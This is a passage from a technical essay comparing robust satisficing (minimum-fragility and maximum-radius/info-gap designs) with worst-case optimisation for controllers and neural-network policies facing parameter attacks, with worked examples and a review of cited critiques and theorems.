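| Maximum radius | −0.960 | 2.04 | 0.608 | 21.8 | 3.4 | 20 (safety stop) |
| Minimum fragility | −1.143 | 2.31 | 0.425 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

The minimum-fragility gain protects less well against moderate attacks than the other gain, but it reduces the effect of large ones. Under an attack of size 0.5, it misses the target that the other gain meets. Under an attack of size 0.75, the damage is less than half what it is with the other gain.

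The minimum-fragility gain depends on the cost of a crash. If that cost rises from 20 to 100, the gain moves to −1.19, close to −1.2, the midpoint between the two edges of stability. When the crash cost is very high, the method does little except keep the gain away from instability. Its guarantee is also loose for modest attacks. With a fragility of 17.5, the guarantee bounds the cost under an attack of size 0.5 at 12.7, but the true worst cost is 4.6. The bound is loose because a single straight line has to cover the whole cost curve, and here the crash determines the line's slope.

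Both forms need a target that some controller meets when there is no attack. When δ = 0, the inequality becomes J(θ, 0) ≤ τ, so no controller can meet a target below the lowest nominal cost, here 1.95. A controller that meets the target under every possible attack has a fragility of zero. If several controllers do this, they tie, and the designer may as well choose the one with the best nominal performance.

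The value of κ also depends on the unit of attack. Zhao and colleagues base the unit on a forecasting model's past errors, so a deviation counts as large if the model has rarely been that wrong. This suits their main application, stocking an online grocery. Their statistical guarantees assume that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. An attack that starts after the past errors were recorded breaks that assumption.

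### The fragility measure

Most work on minimum fragility comes from operations research, where the unknown is usually a probability distribution rather than a parameter. In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) consider a decision maker who uses past data to choose a plan x, such as how to divide money between investments. The plan with the best average result on those data is the nominal optimum. The decision maker sets a target τ somewhat below that result, accepting a lower average in exchange for a plan that withstands more uncertainty.

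Sim, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, write the model out. Let P̂ be the distribution in the data and f(x, z) the reward from plan x when the uncertain quantities turn out to be z. The decision maker looks for the x that permits the smallest κ ≥ 0 with

τ − E_P[ f(x, z) ] ≤ κ · Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P,

where E_P is the average under P. The distance Δ is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, Δ is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, counting the amount of sand times how far it moves. For example, suppose an investment returned 5% in half of the past years and 10% in the rest, but in truth always returns 5%. Half of the sand has to move by 5 points, so the distance is 2.5.

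Long and colleagues set out axioms for a fragility measure and prove what form such a measure must take. Let v = τ − f be the shortfall in an outcome. The fragility of a plan is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which the average of v under P is at most k · Δ(P, P̂) for every P. The main properties follow from this definition. A plan that never falls short has zero fragility, and a plan that falls short on average over the past data has infinite fragility. If one plan falls at least as far short as another in every outcome, it is at least as fragile. Doubling every shortfall doubles the fragility. The fragility of two plans together is at most the sum of their separate fragilities, so the measure never penalises spreading risk. This property matters more to an investor, who can hold two assets at once, than to the owner of a machine that runs one controller at a time.

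A single solution gives a bound at every distance. Sim and colleagues state this bound in terms of probability. For every r ≥ 0, the probability that the true average reward misses the target by more than κr is no higher than the probability that the true distribution lies further than r from the data. These probabilities come from sampling, because the past data may be unrepresentative by chance. When an attacker chooses P, nobody can say how probable a distance greater than r is, so the probability statement is no longer useful, although the inequality with κ still holds.

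Long and colleagues tested their model on a portfolio problem and on network lot-sizing, which is deciding how much stock to order and hold at each of several connected sites. In both, the satisficing solutions improved results on new data by a variety of measures. The researchers see this as reducing the "optimizer's curse", in which the plan that looks best on past data tends to do worse than expected later because its lead was often partly luck.

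Other experiments also favour satisficing. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, 2021) describes earlier work on well-known prediction problems in which satisficing generally did better than worst-case optimisation when the researchers tuned both on held-out data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, 2024) reports that satisficing beat ordinary fitting when samples were small or conditions shifted, and that it was less sensitive to tuning than worst-case optimisation over distributions. These results are encouraging for sampling error and changing conditions, but the experiments did not include an adversary searching for the most damaging change.

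### Satisficing in Markov decision processes

Ruan and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning. Their model allows for uncertainty in the transition probabilities, so it covers attacks on the controlled system but not on the policy's weights.

They describe a policy by how often it does things. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as βᵗ and β is the discount factor. The return is then the sum of r(s, a) u(s, a), which is linear in u. The agent can't act in a state more often than it starts or arrives there, so for each state s

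Σ_a u(s, a) ≤ μ(s) + β Σ p(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Maximising the return under these constraints gives the nominal policy, which takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σ u(s, ·).

If the true probabilities p differ from the estimates p̂, the plan may count on visits to rewarding states that won't take place. The satisficing version tolerates such errors in proportion to the difference. It looks for u and for numbers k(s) ≥ 0 that minimise Σ k(s), subject to

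Σ_a u(s, a) − μ(s) − β Σ p(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) ≤ k(s) · ‖p − p̂‖ for every s and every p,

Σ r(s, a) u(s, a) ≥ τ.

When p = p̂, the right-hand side of the first line is zero, so the policy reaches its target if the estimates are correct. The target can be anywhere between zero and the nominal optimum. If the target equals the nominal optimum, the method returns the nominal policy, and if it is higher, there is no solution.

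Ruan and colleagues call this a soft constraint on the return. Strictly, the target is a hard constraint under the estimated model, and the softness lies in the visit counts. One more step leads back to the return. Let V(s) be the policy's true return from state s, which is never negative because the rewards aren't. Multiplying each visit constraint by V(s) and adding them up gives

return under p ≥ τ − ‖p − p̂‖ · Σ k(s) V(s).

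Since V(s) is at most r_max / (1 − β), the fragility of the return is at most r_max / (1 − β) times Σ k(s). Minimising Σ k(s) lowers this bound, but it may not find the policy whose return is least fragile. The bound is also pessimistic about parameter attacks, because each k(s) must cover the worst p for state s alone, whereas an attacker who makes a floor slippery produces one p for all states.

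The problem as written has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible p. For a fixed u, however, the left-hand side is linear in p, and a linear function's fastest rate of change is the dual norm of its coefficients. For example, if the distance is the largest change in any one probability, the dual norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Ruan and colleagues replace each k(s) with a norm of this kind and add variables to account for probabilities being nonnegative and summing to 1. This turns the problem into a conic programme, a type of finite convex problem that standard software can solve.

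Standard software solves this problem slowly, though. On random problems with 17 states and 17 actions, the commercial solver Gurobi took 552 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for an ordinary robust Markov decision process. Ruan and colleagues treat the problem as a game between one player who chooses u and another who sets penalties for breaking the constraints. In each round, their algorithm adjusts u slightly to lower the total, then adjusts the penalties slightly to raise it. The penalties for each state can be updated by solving a separate, small problem. After N rounds, the remaining error is of the order of 1/N. The algorithm took 9.3 seconds on the same problems, and a variant that adjusts the penalties for only two random states per round took 2.8 seconds. Both stopped within 5% of Gurobi's answer. Seventeen states is very few for robot control, and Ruan and colleagues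 leave continuous states to future work. They also have no equivalent of the Bellman equation, which would let them solve the problem state by state.

Their main test is a simulated river with ten positions, where an agent chooses at each step whether to swim left or right and its reward depends on its position. They gave each method the true transition probabilities and noted the minimum return its policy was meant to achieve, which is the target for a satisficing policy and the worst-case return over a set of possible probabilities for a robust one. The set's radius is the total change allowed in the next-state probabilities. They then altered the probabilities 1,000 times and recorded the returns.

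| Method and setting | Promised return | Median actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Satisficing, target at 90% of nominal | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing, target at 80% | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Satisficing, target at 50% | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust, radius 0.9 | 20.2 | 54.3 |
| Robust, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

With targets of 80% or 90%, the satisficing policies' promised returns are much closer to their actual returns, which Ruan and colleagues count as the method's main advantage. This helps with planning, but the two methods' actual returns hardly differ, and the robust policies did slightly better. Two further tests, on replacing worn machines and on moving around a grid, gave similar results. It also seems unfair to treat a robust policy's promised return as a forecast, because it is a lower bound for the worst case in the set, and random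 changes rarely come close to that case.

Ruan and colleagues also tried robust sets small enough that the promised return was close to the actual returns. Nearly half of the returns, and in some settings most of them, then fell below the promised level. With satisficing policies that had targets of 80% and 85%, returns usually reached the promised level, even when the probabilities had changed a lot. This may be partly because the actual returns were so similar that the lower promised level was easier to reach.

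Another experiment is better evidence that the policies themselves improve. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from 10 to 140 observed moves, or from a very large number, and Ruan and colleagues ran each policy 5,000 times. After tuning, the satisficing policies had the best average return in most cases, and also the best returns at the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles. However, the errors came from small samples, and none of the experiments included an attacker who picked the most harmful p.

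### Neural networks

A method that lists every state won't work for a robot with a camera. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies minimum fragility to training neural networks. The method searches for weights that reach a target level of performance on data like the training data, and whose performance falls as slowly as possible as the data drift away from the training data. Each update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one.

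The tests covered image collections with few examples of some classes, groups of cases where a misleading cue stops working, and natural shifts in tables of numerical data. The method consistently improved results for minority groups and the worst-performing group without lowering overall accuracy.

All of these are shifts in the data distribution, and none involved an attacker. The fragility in question is also to different inputs, whereas someone who rewrites stored weights changes the network and leaves the inputs alone. To protect the weights, the distance would have to measure changes in θ, and training would need a way to find the most harmful changes. That kind of search makes adversarial training computationally demanding, so the low computing requirements may not carry over. Saday and colleagues combine satisficing with an attacker, but for choosing which experiment to run next,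 not for training networks.

### Satisficing as a standard of rationality

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that when probabilities are missing, a rational person should use robust satisficing, and not only because it is convenient. Simon's satisficer settles for an acceptable option because finding the best one takes too much effort. Schwartz and colleagues think unlimited effort wouldn't help, because the information needed to find the best option doesn't exist.

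One example is a student choosing a college. The student could score each college on every quality that matters and weight the scores by their probabilities, but would have to invent most of the probabilities, such as the chance that the best biology professor will leave or that the student will lose interest in biology. Schwartz and colleagues advise the student to decide what would be good enough, and then ask how wrong the estimates could be before each college stopped being good enough. A college with three suitable biologists would still be good enough if one left, unlike a college with only one. The student can see this without estimating the chance that anyone leaves. Mathematically, this approach is the maximum-radius form, which Ben-Haim developed under the name info-gap decision theory.

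They also apply the argument to opponents. A rival's next move may have no relevant history, so any probability assigned to it is likely to be made up. This fits attackers well, since a factory whose controllers nobody has yet attacked has no record from which to estimate how many bits an intruder will change.

Schwartz and colleagues give two reasons for preferring satisficing to minimax in some of these situations. The first is that people can't always say what the worst outcome would be, which is a fair point about attacks without a known limit. The second is that minimax insures against the worst outcome, while satisficing seeks a good enough result across a wide range of outcomes. This is less convincing for attacks, because a maximum-radius controller must meet its target under the most damaging attack of every size up to ε*. Within that radius, it is as pessimistic as any minimax design.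 Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under certain conditions, every minimum-fragility solution is also a worst-case solution for some attack budget.

Another of their arguments applies even when probabilities are available. Near an optimum, many options are about equally good, and it may be impossible to tell which is best, but they can differ greatly in how well they perform when something goes wrong. In the one-number system, for example, moving the gain from −0.79 to −0.96 raises the cost without an attack by less than 5%, but raises the largest attack under which the target is still met by almost 40%.

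### Hidden probabilities

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two challenges to robust satisficing. The version they discuss grew out of work on problems such as climate policy at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts evaluate each policy in many simulated futures, or under many candidate probability distributions, and prefer a policy that does well enough in more of them.

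Their first challenge is that anyone who says a policy succeeds in more futures has to decide how much each future counts. Counting each one once treats them all as equally likely, so a method that was supposed to do without probabilities would depend on them. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that an early operations research paper on robustness openly acknowledged this assumption. Its rule was equivalent to giving every future the same probability and scoring acceptable outcomes 1 and all others 0.

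Someone who thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be 10% or 30% has in effect put it at 20%, so saying that only the probabilities themselves are uncertain doesn't help either.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that a probability applies to a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. If the alternatives are candidate distributions, and the evidence doesn't single out any of them as correct, then a measure of how many favour a policy isn't a probability. They are unsure how widely this reply applies, since analysts often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails if the alternatives are states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. Attacks are alternatives of this kind, because the attacker makes one particular change δ.

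The maximum-radius and minimum-fragility forms avoid part of this objection because they measure distances rather than count cases. Suppose one controller tolerates every attack up to 0.6 and another is guaranteed to tolerate only those up to 0.4. The first set of attacks contains the second, so it is larger however its members are weighted. Schwartz and colleagues defend their position in much the same way.

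But the choice of distance involves a judgement too. In the one-number system, the maximum-radius gain of −0.96 meets the target for shifts between −0.61 and +0.61, and the nominal gain of −0.79 meets it for shifts between −0.77 and +0.44. Someone who expects a shift of about −0.7 should choose the nominal gain. Preferring the symmetrical range means treating upward and downward shifts as equally important, which is hard to justify for natural errors without some view of how likely each is. Schwartz and colleagues accept that, under some conditions, more robustness amounts to a higher probability of a satisfactory outcome.

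The case for satisficing is stronger when a deliberate attacker, rather than nature, changes the parameters. An attacker who knows the controller will shift the gain in whichever direction needs the smaller change to cause failure. Only the distance to the nearest failure then matters, 0.61 for one gain and 0.44 for the other, and extra room in the other direction doesn't help. This argument uses no probabilities, but it works only if the distance measures the attacker's effort. The number of altered bits may be a fairly good measure of effort, but the size of a change in a gain often isn't, because an intruder who can overwrite a stored number can write a large one as easily as a small one.

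### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is that robustness doesn't require satisficing. An analyst could choose the policy that is best under the largest share of candidate distributions, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should count how often a policy is good enough instead.

One argument for fixing a satisfactory target comes from voting theory, with each candidate distribution treated as a voter and each policy as an option on the ballot. Choosing the policy that is most often best is like an election in which everyone names one favourite. Choosing the policy that is most often good enough is like approval voting, in which everyone may support as many options as they like. Suppose 40% of voters favour a carbon tax and 60% favour a tax combined with a subsidy, so the combination wins. If someone then proposes two versions of the combination, with a larger and a smaller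 subsidy, its supporters may split into two groups of 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would back both versions, and one of the two would still win. This matters for controllers because engineers can make endless near-copies of one by slightly changing a gain.

The defence requires a fixed threshold. If "good enough" means close to the best available option, adding an option can move the threshold and change which option is chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject thresholds based on regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best possible one, although the analysts they discuss usually use regret.

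Their objection also applies to targets that designers set as an accepted loss against the nominal optimum, as Long and colleagues do. Suppose the target is 10% above the lowest nominal cost. Controller A has a nominal cost of 10, which rises by 1 per unit of attack. Controller B has a nominal cost of 10.8, which rises by only 0.1 per unit. The target is 11, which A meets up to an attack of size 1 and B up to size 2, so B is chosen. Adding controller C, which has a nominal cost of 9.5 but fails under almost any attack, lowers the target to 10.45. B now misses the target even without an attack, so the choice switches to A, even though nobody would use C.

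A target taken from the job itself avoids this. Mogensen and Thorstad give a similar reason for using fixed thresholds when the danger is a catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if no policy could prevent it by then. Similarly, a drone that leaves its corridor and hits a building has failed, even if no other controller would have kept it inside.

Their defence shows only that approval voting has an advantage over naming one favourite. Other voting methods also avoid naming a single favourite and need no threshold, which Mogensen and Thorstad regard as the most serious obstacle to justifying satisficing. A threshold also discards information, since a maximum-radius design with a target of 4 treats a cost of 3.99 as a success and 4.01 as a failure. That makes sense if 4 is a physical limit, such as the position of a wall, but not if it is just a round number on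 an energy bill.

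## Whether the two methods give the same answer

For the one-number system in the first section, a worst-case designer with a budget of 0.4 chose a gain of −0.87, and a satisficing designer with a target of 4 chose −0.96. If the satisficing designer had set the target at 2.63, the maximum cost guaranteed by the worst-case design, both would have chosen −0.87. Critics of satisficing think such agreement occurs because the method is worst-case optimisation under another name. Defenders reply that the two kinds of designer start from different knowledge and often make different choices.

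One can always write satisficing as a worst-case problem of some kind. But whether it gives the same controller as minimising the worst-case cost depends on the form of satisficing and on how the cost responds to attacks.

### The charge against info-gap theory

The books that introduced info-gap theory, the best-known version of maximum-radius satisficing, call it "radically different" from other theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that its central model is an instance of Wald's worst-case rule. Applied to controllers, his proof lets the designer choose both the parameters θ and an attack size ε. The attacker then picks any attack δ no larger than ε, and the designer receives

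φ(θ, ε, δ) = ε if J(θ, δ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The designer gets nothing if some attack of size ε or less makes the controller miss the target, because the attacker will use it, and gets ε otherwise. The designer's best guaranteed payoff is therefore the largest ε at which some controller meets the target under every such attack, and that controller is the maximum-radius design.

In his 2011 paper, Sniedovich extended the proof to any problem of maximising a quantity subject to a condition that must hold in every possible state. Minimum-fragility satisficing is also such a problem, with −κ as the quantity to maximise.

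The proof is correct, but the word "disguise" overstates what it shows. Its payoff is an attack size rather than a cost, and the designer chooses the limit on the attack. An engineer who minimises the worst-case cost over a fixed uncertainty set is solving a different problem, and the proof does not guarantee that the two problems give the same gain.

Sniedovich also objects that the method covers only the neighbourhood of one estimate. He proves that the maximum-radius answer stays the same however large the full range of possible values is, provided the range extends a little beyond the radius. With the same target, a designer who fears shifts of up to 1 gets the same gain as one who fears shifts of up to 1,000. In his example, an investor splits money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the best split under this method has 60% in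 the first asset and tolerates errors of up to 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the best split is half in each and tolerates errors of up to 14.1. He argues that when nobody trusts the estimates, there is no reason to protect the area around one pair rather than another.

For parameter attacks, the strength of this objection depends on what the attacker changes. The designer knows exactly what gain the controller stores before an attack, so the uncertainty set is centred on a known value. The matrices A and B of the controlled system are estimated from measurements, and if those estimates are badly wrong, tolerance of changes around them is of little use. Worst-case designs that use a ball around the estimates have the same weakness, so the objection favours worst-case design only when its uncertainty set covers all plausible values.

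Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, adds that the info-gap model is equivalent to an older one, the radius of stability, which in control is the size of the smallest change that destabilises a system. He is criticising info-gap theory's claim to be new. But for someone defending a controller, the equivalence counts in the method's favour, because an attacker would look for the smallest change that destabilises the system.

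### Why a maximum-radius design is also a worst-case design

The two methods can recommend the same controller. As before, W(θ, ε) is the highest cost that any attack of size ε or less can cause. Suppose W varies continuously with ε for every design, and θ₁ is a maximum-radius design for the target τ, with radius ε*. A short proof shows that θ₁ then also minimises the worst-case cost for the budget ε*.

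To see why, suppose that a rival θ₂ did strictly better, so that

W(θ₂, ε*) < W(θ₁, ε*) ≤ τ.

The rival's worst-case cost is strictly below the target at ε*. This cost varies continuously with attack size, so it is still no higher than the target for slightly larger attacks. The rival therefore tolerates larger attacks than θ₁, which contradicts the assumption that θ₁ has the largest radius.

The proof doesn't require a linear system, a convex cost or a small number of parameters, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a controller with a single gain. It assumes that the maximum-radius design is known, but finding that design is rarely possible for a large network.

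The inference to "slightly larger attacks" can fail when the attack budget must be a whole number, such as a count of altered bits. Suppose the target is 3, and two altered bits can raise the cost of policy A to 2.9 and the cost of policy B to 2.5, while three can raise either cost above 6. Both policies tolerate two altered bits but not three, even though B has the lower cost at two. A satisficing designer may therefore choose either policy, but only B can be the worst-case design for two bits.

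This kind of failure occurs only when designs tie on radius. Any policy with a lower worst-case cost than A at two bits also meets the target at two bits, so its radius is at least as large as A's. A designer who breaks ties by choosing the lowest worst-case cost at the shared radius always gets a worst-case design.

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, prove a result that holds in both directions. They studied how many animals in a herd of 250 a border inspector should test when the infection rate is unknown. With a target of 3 million for the expected loss, the info-gap answer was to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected loss within the target for infection probabilities of up to about 0.15% per animal. The worst-case approach gave essentially the same answers, and Troffaes and Gosling looked for the reason.

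Let W*(ε) be the lowest worst-case cost that any design achieves for attacks up to ε. Troffaes and Gosling show that the two methods recommend exactly the same designs if W*(ε) equals the target and W* rises at a positive rate immediately beyond ε. Unlike Sniedovich, they keep the original cost function and variables, so their theorem applies directly to the designs the methods recommend.

They also show what happens when either condition fails:

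| | Worst-case cost of design 1 | Worst-case cost of design 2 | Maximum radius | Worst-case choice at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, target 3 | ε up to size 1, then 3 + ε | 1 + ε up to size 1, then 4 + ε | Tie, both 1 | Design 1 |
| Flat stretch, target 0 | 0 up to size 1, then ε − 1 | 0 up to size 2, then ε − 2 | Design 2 | Tie, both cost 0 |

Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would accept the worst-case choice in the example with the jump and the satisficing choice in the example with the flat stretch. This seems right, because in each example the chosen method breaks a tie that the other leaves unresolved.

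Flat stretches can easily arise in control. The safety stop from the previous section caps the cost at 20, and every gain reaches that worst-case cost once the attack budget exceeds 0.92. Worst-case optimisation then ranks all gains equally, even a good one and one that is unstable without any attack. A satisficing designer with a target of 4 would still choose a gain of −0.96.

Some researchers use the connection between the two methods to do calculations. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes work that rewrites classical robust problems as a search for the largest uncertainty set under which a given target can still be met.

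### The same gain from a target and from a budget

In the one-number system, it is possible to work out the match between targets and budgets exactly. With g = K + δ as the gain in force, the cost is J = (1 + g²) / (1 − (1.2 + g)²), and multiplying out the condition J ≤ τ gives

(1 + τ) g² + 2.4 τ g + 1 + 0.44 τ ≤ 0.

The gains that meet the target therefore form an interval with

midpoint −1.2 τ / (1 + τ) and half-width √(τ² − 1.44 τ − 1) / (1 + τ).

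The attacker can push the gain K in either direction, so a satisficing designer places K at the midpoint of the interval, and the half-width is the maximum attack radius. A worst-case designer starts from the attacker's budget, finds the lowest cost level whose interval is wide enough to contain every gain the attacker can produce, and arrives at the same midpoint.

With a target of 3, the interval runs from −1.38 to −0.42, so its midpoint is K = −0.90 and its half-width is 0.48. The worst-case design for a budget of 0.48 is also K = −0.90, with a worst cost of 3. Other targets and budgets match as follows.

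| Target | Matching budget | Gain K under both methods | Cost with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.80 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.90 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0.61 | −0.96 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 0.84 | −1.09 | 2.22 |
| 16.7 | 0.90 | −1.13 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −1.19 | 2.41 |

The relationship is far from proportional. Raising the target from 10 to 100 increases the budget by only 0.14 and barely changes the gain.

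When the attack budget is 1 or more, no satisficing target gives the same answer as worst-case optimisation. The loop is stable only if the applied gain lies strictly between −2.2 and −0.2. This interval has width 2, so an attacker who can shift the gain by 1 in either direction can destabilise any controller. Every gain then has an infinite worst-case cost, which leaves worst-case optimisation with no basis for choosing one. Satisficing still gives an answer for any target above 1.95, the lowest nominal cost.

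### Ben-Haim's reply

In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) accepts that satisficing and minimax sometimes lead to the same decision, but gives several reasons for treating them as different methods. His subject is monetary policy, but most of his reasons also apply to parameter attacks.

Ben-Haim's main point is that a minimax analyst needs to know the greatest possible error in the model, while a satisficing analyst needs only the model and a target to work out how wrong the model could be before the outcome became unacceptable. For a controller, the greatest possible error depends on the attacker's access, skill and equipment, about which the designer may know almost nothing. Ben-Haim adds that the minimax choice depends on extreme events, which people usually understand least. A minimax analyst also doesn't check whether the best worst-case outcome is good enough.

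In the one-number system, suppose the job requires a cost of at most 3 and the attacker can shift the gain by up to 0.48, but neither designer knows this limit. The satisficing designer still chooses a gain of −0.90. The worst-case designer assumes a limit of 0.9 to be safe and chooses −1.13.

| Gain K | How the designer arrived at it | Cost with no attack | Worst cost, shifts up to 0.48 | Worst cost, shifts up to 0.9 |
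|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.79 | Nominal optimum | 1.95 | 5.1 | Unlimited |
| −0.90 | Target of 3 | 1.99 | 3.00 | Unlimited |
| −1.13 | Assumed budget of 0.9 | 2.29 | 4.33 | 16.7 |

Designing for the worst case raises the cost by 15% when there is no attack and also makes the controller perform worse against the real attacker. The gain of −1.13 suits very large shifts, but it makes the controller overreact under a moderate shift away from zero.

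If the attacker could really shift the gain by 0.9, however, the satisficing choice of −0.90 would be disastrous, because a shift of +0.9 would leave no control at all. A gain of −1.13 would keep the loop stable and the cost at or below 16.7, although no gain could meet the target of 3 against such an attacker. The satisficing designer avoided guessing the attacker's strength, but had to accept whatever protection the target allowed. A badly chosen target therefore does as much harm as a badly chosen budget. With a target of 16.7, the satisficing method also gives a gain of −1.13.

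Ben-Haim also argues that the two methods can lead to different choices from the same information. Suppose an attack of size ε gives controller A a worst-case loss of 2 + 3ε and controller B a worst-case loss of 3 + ε, and we know that ε can't exceed 1. A minimax analyst chooses B, because its worst-case loss at that limit is 4, compared with 5 for A. A satisficing analyst who wants a worst-case loss of at most 3.2 chooses A, which meets that target for attacks up to 0.4, compared with 0.2 for B.

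This is consistent with the proof above, because A is the worst-case design for a budget of 0.4. The minimax analyst uses a budget of 1 because it is the true limit, whereas the target implies a smaller budget. The better choice depends on how the attacker behaves. If the attacker always uses the full budget of 1, both designs will miss the target, but B will suffer less damage than A. If attackers vary in strength, A will meet the target more often than B.

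Ben-Haim has a theorem about this last possibility. If the outcome depends on a single uncertain number and only gets worse as that number rises, the design with the larger radius is at least as likely to meet the target, whatever the probabilities are. Shifts in a gain don't satisfy this condition, because the cost can rise whether the gain shifts up or down. The condition does hold if the uncertain number is the attacker's budget and every attacker uses the most damaging attack within their budget. The controller then meets its target exactly when the attacker's budget is no larger than the controller's radius. The maximum-radius design therefore has the best chance of meeting the target under any distribution of attackers' budgets, as long as the choice of controller doesn't affect who attacks it. This is probably the best argument for satisficing when a designer has a real target and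 no knowledge of the attacker.

### Minimum fragility needs stronger conditions

The agreement is less general for the minimum-fragility form. Kurtz and van Parys prove in their Theorem 1 that at least one minimum-fragility design is also a worst-case design for some budget, under these main conditions:

- The permitted designs form a closed, bounded, convex set, so that a mixture of two permitted designs is also permitted.
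- The cost is convex in the design, so that a mixture never costs more than the corresponding average of the two costs.
- The cost is concave in the attacked parameter, so that along any straight line the damage grows at a steady or slowing rate.
- The possible parameter values also form a closed, bounded, convex set, and the measure of attack size is convex.

The cost must also vary continuously, some design must have finite fragility, and the target must lie between the lowest nominal cost and the lowest worst-case cost over all possible attacks. If the cost is strictly concave in the attacked parameter, every minimum-fragility design is a worst-case design for some budget.

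The argument depends on mixing designs. A design's fragility is the slope of the flattest straight line that starts at the target and never falls below the design's worst-case cost curve. If the curve is strictly concave, the line touches it at a single attack size, ε₀. If another design had a lower worst-case cost at ε₀, mixing a little of it into the original design would lower the curve there, and a small enough mixture would keep the curve below the line everywhere else. A flatter line would then fit, so the original design couldn't have had the lowest fragility.

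Kurtz and van Parys give two examples in which a condition fails. In the first, the designer must choose one of three designs and cannot mix them. Their worst-case costs are 2ε, 1 + ε and about 0.5 + 1.77ε. With a target of 0.5, the second design misses the target even without an attack. The first has a fragility of 2 and the third 1.77, so the third is the satisficing choice. A worst-case designer would never choose it, because the first design has a lower worst-case cost for budgets up to 1 and the second for larger ones. If mixtures were possible, an equal blend of the first two would have a worst-case cost of 0.5 + 1.12ε, which is better than the third design against any attack. An engineer choosing among a few finished controllers is in much the same position, since averaging their parameters may not produce a working controller.

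In the other example, the cost isn't strictly concave, and the worst-case cost of a design x is (x − 1)² + ε. The worst-case choice is x = 1 for every budget. With a target of 0.25, every x between 0.5 and 1.5 has a fragility of 1, so satisficing may return any of them. Choosing the tied design with the lowest nominal cost gives x = 1 here, which matches the worst-case choice.

The one-number system fails the concavity condition. Its cost is convex in the gain, with a minimum at −0.79, and rises steeply near the two edges of stability. Because the attacker adds δ to K, the cost is also convex in δ. The same problem arises for any attack that adds something to the controller's own parameters. The cost is then a function of θ + δ, which can be convex in θ and concave in δ only if it is a straight line. The theorem therefore helps little with attacks on stored gains or weights, though it may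 apply to some attacks on the controlled system.

Without a safety stop, no gain in the one-number system has finite fragility. More generally, Kurtz and van Parys note that fragility can be finite only if the lowest worst-case cost is finite and grows at most in proportion to the attack.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the two methods to agree. With the safety stop at 20 and a target of 4, the minimum-fragility gain in the previous section was −1.143. A worst-case designer who ignored the stop and assumed a budget of 0.92 would choose the same gain. The crash determines the slope of the line, so the gain with the flattest line is the one that allows the largest shift before the cost reaches 20.

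### Translating between targets and budgets

Where the convexity conditions do hold, there is an exchange rate between the two methods. Zhao and colleagues rewrite the worst-case problem for a budget ε as

minimise over θ, τ and κ ≥ 0: τ + κε, subject to J(θ, δ) ≤ τ + κ · d(δ) for every δ.

The constraint defines fragility. A worst-case designer in effect chooses a target and a fragility together, while a satisficing designer fixes the target and minimises the fragility. At matching settings, κ is the rate at which the guaranteed cost rises as the budget grows. If κ is 2, increasing the budget by 0.1 raises the guaranteed cost by about 0.2.

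This correspondence holds when the uncertainty affects a single cost or constraint. It can fail with several uncertain constraints, such as a walking robot's limits on energy use and tilt, because the designer needs some rule for weighing one constraint's fragility against another's.

*From Optimization to Satisficing* proves that the two methods give a seller the same selling strategy if the target and the budget satisfy a certain equation, but finding the target that matches a given budget is difficult. Matching the target and budget is easier with the maximum-radius form, because solving it for a target also gives the corresponding budget.

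An experiment by Kurtz and van Parys suggests that whether a designer chooses a target or a budget matters in practice, even when the solutions coincide. The task was to meet a requirement at the lowest cost by combining 50 items whose costs were uncertain. They tried satisficing targets between 20% and 100% above the lowest nominal cost, and each led to a solution that worst-case optimisation would also give for some budget. But the budgets that worked well on new data were so small that their uncertainty sets didn't contain a single training point. A designer could have found these budgets by trial and error, but nobody would have chosen such sets as an honest description of the uncertainty. The data were random, so the experiment doesn't show which budgets work against an attacker.

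### Neural network policies

Neural networks also violate the condition that the cost is convex in the design. A small network with two neurons, controlling the one-number system, shows why. Each neuron multiplies the state by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by an output weight. One neuron has input weight 1 and output weight −0.8, and the other has input weight −1 and output weight 0.8. The first responds to positive states and the second to negative ones, so together they produce u = −0.8x, which stabilises the loop.

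The cost is not convex in the weights. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights but not the policy, so both lists have the same cost. Convexity would require the average of the two lists to have no higher cost, but every weight in that average is zero, so the network outputs zero and the state grows by a fifth at each step. Larger networks have many more such swaps, and their cost is not convex for the same reason.

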